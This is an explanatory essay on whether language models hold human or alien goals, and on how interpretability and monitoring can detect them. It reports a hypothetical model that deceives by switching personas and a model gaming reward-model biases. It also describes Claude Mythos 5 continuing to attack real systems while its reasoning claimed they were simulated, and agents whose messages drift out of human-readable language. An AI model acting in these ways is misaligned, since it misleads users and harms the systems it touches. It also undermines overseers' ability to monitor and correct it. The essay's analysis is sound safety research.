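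The rival view compares a language model to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the model has its own goals, which may be inscrutable, and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves them. The opposite extreme compares the model to an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals.

Outside conversations, there is little sign of a hidden agent. When Marks and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a model without later training might. They found an exception when they wrote a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide between a task Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it avoids, and had the model continue the message. In one version, the model wrote the result that led to the preferred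 task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Before its later training, the same model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

A preference therefore appeared outside the Assistant's own replies. On the shoggoth view, it belongs to the underlying model. Alternatively, the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text. Either way, this preference is easy to recognise, since the avoided task was a plan to poison a city's water supply.

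The best argument for the shoggoth view is that goal-directed behaviour can arise without human examples, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go by playing themselves. Language models might acquire goals in the same way as developers expand the later stages of training. Marks and colleagues reply that training should adapt characters the model already has more easily than it builds a new agent. They also say their theory seemed no less useful in 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially. In one study they cite, under 1% of features were specific to the later training, but they add that features carried over from the original training may be easier to interpret, so researchers could be underestimating what is new. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

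### From human concepts to human-like goals

An optimist could combine this evidence into an argument:

1. Models represent mostly human concepts.
2. A model's goals are built from what it represents.
3. Goals built from human concepts are human-like.

It would follow that a model's goals are human-like.

The evidence for the first premise supports only the weaker claim that models represent many human concepts. Even if 99% of a model's concepts were human, its most important goal could depend on one of the others. The argument requires the concepts that guide the model's choices to be human. The persona and emotion studies provide direct evidence that they are, but only for a few kinds of behaviour that people could already describe.

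The second premise has some experimental support. The researchers who developed the lens trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model also behaved better when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and removing their directions undid most of the improvement, so concepts the model could put into words were guiding its behaviour.

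But a system can also pursue an outcome that it doesn't represent as a goal. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that is trained to keep users engaged and learns to switch characters until one holds the user's interest. None of the characters has to care about engagement, and the switching could be a simple reflex.

In another example, developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If it switches to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, neither character lies, but the system as a whole is deceptive. People can easily understand what these imaginary systems do, but they couldn't find it out by reading the characters' thoughts.

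The third premise is ambiguous. If "human-like" means that people can understand the goal, the premise is true almost by definition, except for goals that combine familiar concepts in ways too complicated to follow. If it means that the goal resembles people's actual aims, the premise is false. For example, putting chocolate in as many recipes as possible and discouraging visits to the doctor are easy goals to understand, but nobody would have them as aims in life.

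These oddities might serve a human purpose. If the audited model was pursuing high scores, it was acting much like a student who fills essays with long words because the examiner likes them. The student knows the long words are only a means to good marks and would drop them for an examiner with different tastes. But a model could learn to favour chocolate for its own sake, and it would then have an aim that is easy to state but that no person shares.

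The optimistic argument therefore gives some reason to expect that people could understand a model's goals if they found them, but much less reason to expect that they would like those goals.

### From an unexplained remainder to hidden goals

A pessimist could argue from what researchers have failed to explain:

1. Current methods leave much of a model's activity unexplained.
2. Some of that activity represents alien concepts.
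3. Some of those concepts serve as goals.

On this argument, models have hidden goals that people can't recognise.

The first premise is true, but the second doesn't follow from it, because methods also miss familiar things that are rare, always present or stored on a curve. For example, researchers wrote the planted objective in English, but someone looking only at the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on general text would have counted it as part of the unexplained remainder.

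The third premise needs separate evidence. Training a model to predict text encourages it to learn regularities that people never noticed, but there is no obvious reason the model would then pursue them. If a model has an alien concept, it may well concern something like the rhythm of legal prose. To support the premise, researchers would have to change part of the model's unexplained activity and show that the model then worked towards a different outcome.

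I think the pessimist has a better argument, based on rewards. The 52 biases in the audit had names because researchers invented them. A real reward model might overrate some mixture of tone, length and layout that nobody has a concept for, and a model trained against it could learn to produce that mixture. Ordinary training would then have given the model an aim that people couldn't state. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it is at least a specific way an alien goal could arise.

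Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, reached a much stronger conclusion before most of this research existed. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts and are utterly alien. He thought that whatever was going on inside GPT-3 would probably translate badly into human terms, even if people could see the thoughts behind its numbers.

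The claim that current language models are alien throughout is hard to reconcile with the experiments. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", "reward" with "penalty" and calm with desperation inside models, the answers mostly changed as those words would suggest. In Yudkowsky's defence, such experiments can only reveal the part of a model that translates into human concepts, and his main concern was systems far more capable than GPT-3. These are reasons to take seriously the possibility that models are partly alien, or will become so, but they don't show that current models are alien throughout.

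### Monitors limited to human categories

Pierucci and colleagues make a more cautious argument about safety. Evaluators test for misconduct that people can already name, such as deception, power-seeking and flattery. A model's behaviour might fit one of these descriptions even though a different distinction inside the model produced it. That distinction, which need not be a goal, might combine facts about who is watching, what tools are available and how close a task is to completion in a way that matches nothing in human psychology. A monitor that looked only for deception could then miss the cause of an action and fail to predict when the model would act that way again.

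Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a series of incidents in 2026. Anthropic's evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to real systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they weren't. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model still didn't reliably stop attacking them. Anthropic then cautioned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues don't treat this as a case of an alien concept, and there are more ordinary explanations, such as reasoning biased towards finishing the task.

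A monitor doesn't have to understand a representation to detect it. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad answers into GPT-4o's training data, the villain latent became noticeably more active once 5% of the data was bad, while their behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. A latent that nobody has named could give the same warning. This would fit the search that Pierucci and colleagues propose, which leaves the question of meaning until later.

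This reply only partly works. Wang and colleagues could tell that the villain latent mattered because they had a measure of malicious behaviour to test it against. For an unnamed latent, researchers would have to decide which effects to look for, and they would probably choose effects that people already worry about. Their tests would catch an alien cause of a familiar harm, such as breaking into a computer, but might miss one whose effects seemed harmless in every test.

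Pierucci and colleagues also suggest that training AI agents to cooperate could make models less familiar, because each agent benefits from sending any signal the others can use, whether or not people can read it. In earlier experiments by Lee, Cho and Kiela, agents that began by communicating in ordinary language drifted away from it once training rewarded them only for success at a shared task. The same pressure could reshape the concepts behind the messages. We expect language models to have human concepts mainly because they are trained on human writing, and the influence of that writing could weaken as models learn more from one another.
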